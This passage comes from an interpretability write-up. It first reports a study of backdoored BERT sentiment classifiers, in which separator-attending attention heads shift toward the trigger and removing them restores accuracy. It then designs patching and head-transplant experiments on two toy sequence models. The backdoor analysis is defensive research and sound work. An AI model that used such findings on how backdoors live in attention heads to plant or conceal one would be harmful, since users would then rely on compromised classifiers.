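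The researchers looked for heads in which many positions attended most strongly to the same token. If that token was a comma, a full stop or one of BERT's special markers, they called the head a separator head. They then checked which heads shifted their attention to the trigger. Among models trained on film reviews, 86% of the backdoored ones had at least one separator head that did so, compared with 1% of the clean ones.

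Lyu's later dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, includes the full counts and the results of removing the shifted heads. The table shows the share of heads that shifted and how many percentage points of accuracy on triggered reviews the models regained when the researchers removed one type of shifted head.

| Training data | Separator heads that shifted | Other heads that shifted | Regained: separator heads | Regained: heads focused on sentiment words | Regained: heads focused on other words |
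|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 29% | 70% | 22.3 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| SST-2 | 18% | 82% | 15.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Yelp | 32% | 80% | 21.6 | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| Amazon | 27% | 80% | 16.5 | 2.8 | 8.1 |

Most separator heads did not respond to the trigger, but those that did contributed most to the backdoor. The dissertation suggests that this is because they outnumbered the other shifted heads, but their number doesn't seem to fully explain it. On IMDB, the models regained 1.6 points per separator head removed, compared with 0.9 per head focused on other words and 0.4 per head focused on sentiment words. Separator heads also had the largest effect per head on SST-2 and Yelp, though not on Amazon.

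These figures are rough because the effects of several heads aren't additive. Removing the heads also blocked the part of the residual stream that normally bypasses each one, so the figures may overstate the heads' own contribution.

All of the classifiers inherited their separator heads from the same pretrained model, bert-base-uncased, so finding these heads in both clean and backdoored models is not evidence that separate training produces them. The results do show that an inherited head can take on a new behaviour. An investigator who set aside every separator head as shared structure would have missed the heads that mattered most to this backdoor.

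### Locating the rule in models A and B

An experimenter could begin by ablating the matched separator-attending heads in models A and B, using the controls described earlier, and comparing the errors. If the heads only signal that the answer has begun, both models should start at the wrong time. If they also supply SEP's location, both models may fetch wrong letters too, so content errors alone don't show that the head carries the rule. Stronger evidence would be model B starting to copy, or errors in one model with no equivalent in the other.

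The next step is to patch other components within each model. At position 5 of "BOS a b c SEP", both models should write b as their second answer letter. The experimenter replaces one component's output at that position with its output at position 6 of a run on "BOS x y z SEP", where model A should write z and model B should write x.

| Information the patched output carries | Model A writes | Model B writes |
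|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer has begun, or where SEP is | b | b |
| Which input position to read | c | a |
| The letter itself | z | x |

If the models use something like the iteration circuit, the separator-attending head should give the first result, the layer 1 MLP the second and the fetching head the third. The rule would then enter between the separator-attending head and the output of the MLP.

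This test can't distinguish a component that records the position to read from one that records only the distance past SEP, because either would make A write c and B write a. The distance is part of the format and is the same in both models, whereas the position to read depends on the rule. Moving a component's output from one model to the other can help tell the two apart.

### Transplanting a head's output

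The residual streams of A and B use different coordinates, so the experimenter first needs a map between them. Let $r_A(p)$ and $r_B(p)$ be the two streams after layer 1 at the same position $p$ of the same input. A linear map can be fitted by least squares:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \sum_p \lVert r_A(p)\,W - r_B(p)\rVert^2$$

The experimenter then runs model B and replaces the output of its separator-attending head with $h_A(p)\hat{W}$, where $h_A(p)$ is the output of A's matching head. The same $\hat{W}$ can translate a single head's contribution because the stream is a sum and a linear map acts on each term separately.

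The test is useful only if B fails without its own head. Otherwise B could succeed whatever the experimenter inserted.

| What model B does after the transplant | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Starts on time and reverses | A's head supplies what B needs from its own head, and the reversal rule lies elsewhere in B |
| Starts on time but copies | A's head carries part of the copying rule |
| Starts on time but writes letters that fit neither rule | B's head also helped fetch letters, in a way that A's head does not |
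| Starts at the wrong time | The heads supply different information, or the map is inaccurate |

If transplanting the head from model A to model B fails, the experimenter can try the same transplant between two copies of A trained with different seeds. If that also fails, the map may be at fault, or the two copies may have learned different heads. If it works, the difference in behaviour between A and B is the more likely cause. Repeating the procedure with the layer 1 MLP would show whether its output is interchangeable too. If the separator-attending head transfers and the MLP doesn't, the rule probably first takes effect in the MLP.

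A success is harder to interpret if the map is flexible enough to do part of B's computation. Suppose the experimenter fits a separate map for a component that records which input letter to read. For the $k$-th answer letter, A reads input letter $k$ and B reads letter $n+1-k$, where $n$ is the input length. If every input has three letters, B's number is $4-k$, so a map that flips the sign and adds 4 would turn A's number into B's, and B would reverse correctly. The two components would seem interchangeable even though A's follows the input order and B's follows the reverse order.

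Varying the input length prevents this error unless the component's output also contains $n$, which the linear map would need for the conversion. A small neural network in place of the linear map could learn more complicated conversions.

The separator-attending head's output after SEP should be nearly the same whatever the letters are. With inputs of three, four and five letters, the map may therefore have to handle only three distinct vectors. A linear map can send three linearly independent vectors to any three targets, so it could succeed even if the heads had nothing in common. Testing the map on new letters wouldn't reveal this, because the head would produce nearly the same three vectors. The experimenter has to test the map on an input length that the fit didn't include.

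Restricting the map to a single rotation of the whole stream leaves less room for such conversions. The experimenter should also repeat the transplant with an unrelated head from A, a head from an untrained model and the average output of B's own head, fitting a new map whenever the source model changes. If B reverses equally well with any of these, its success with A's separator-attending head is not evidence that the two models share that head.
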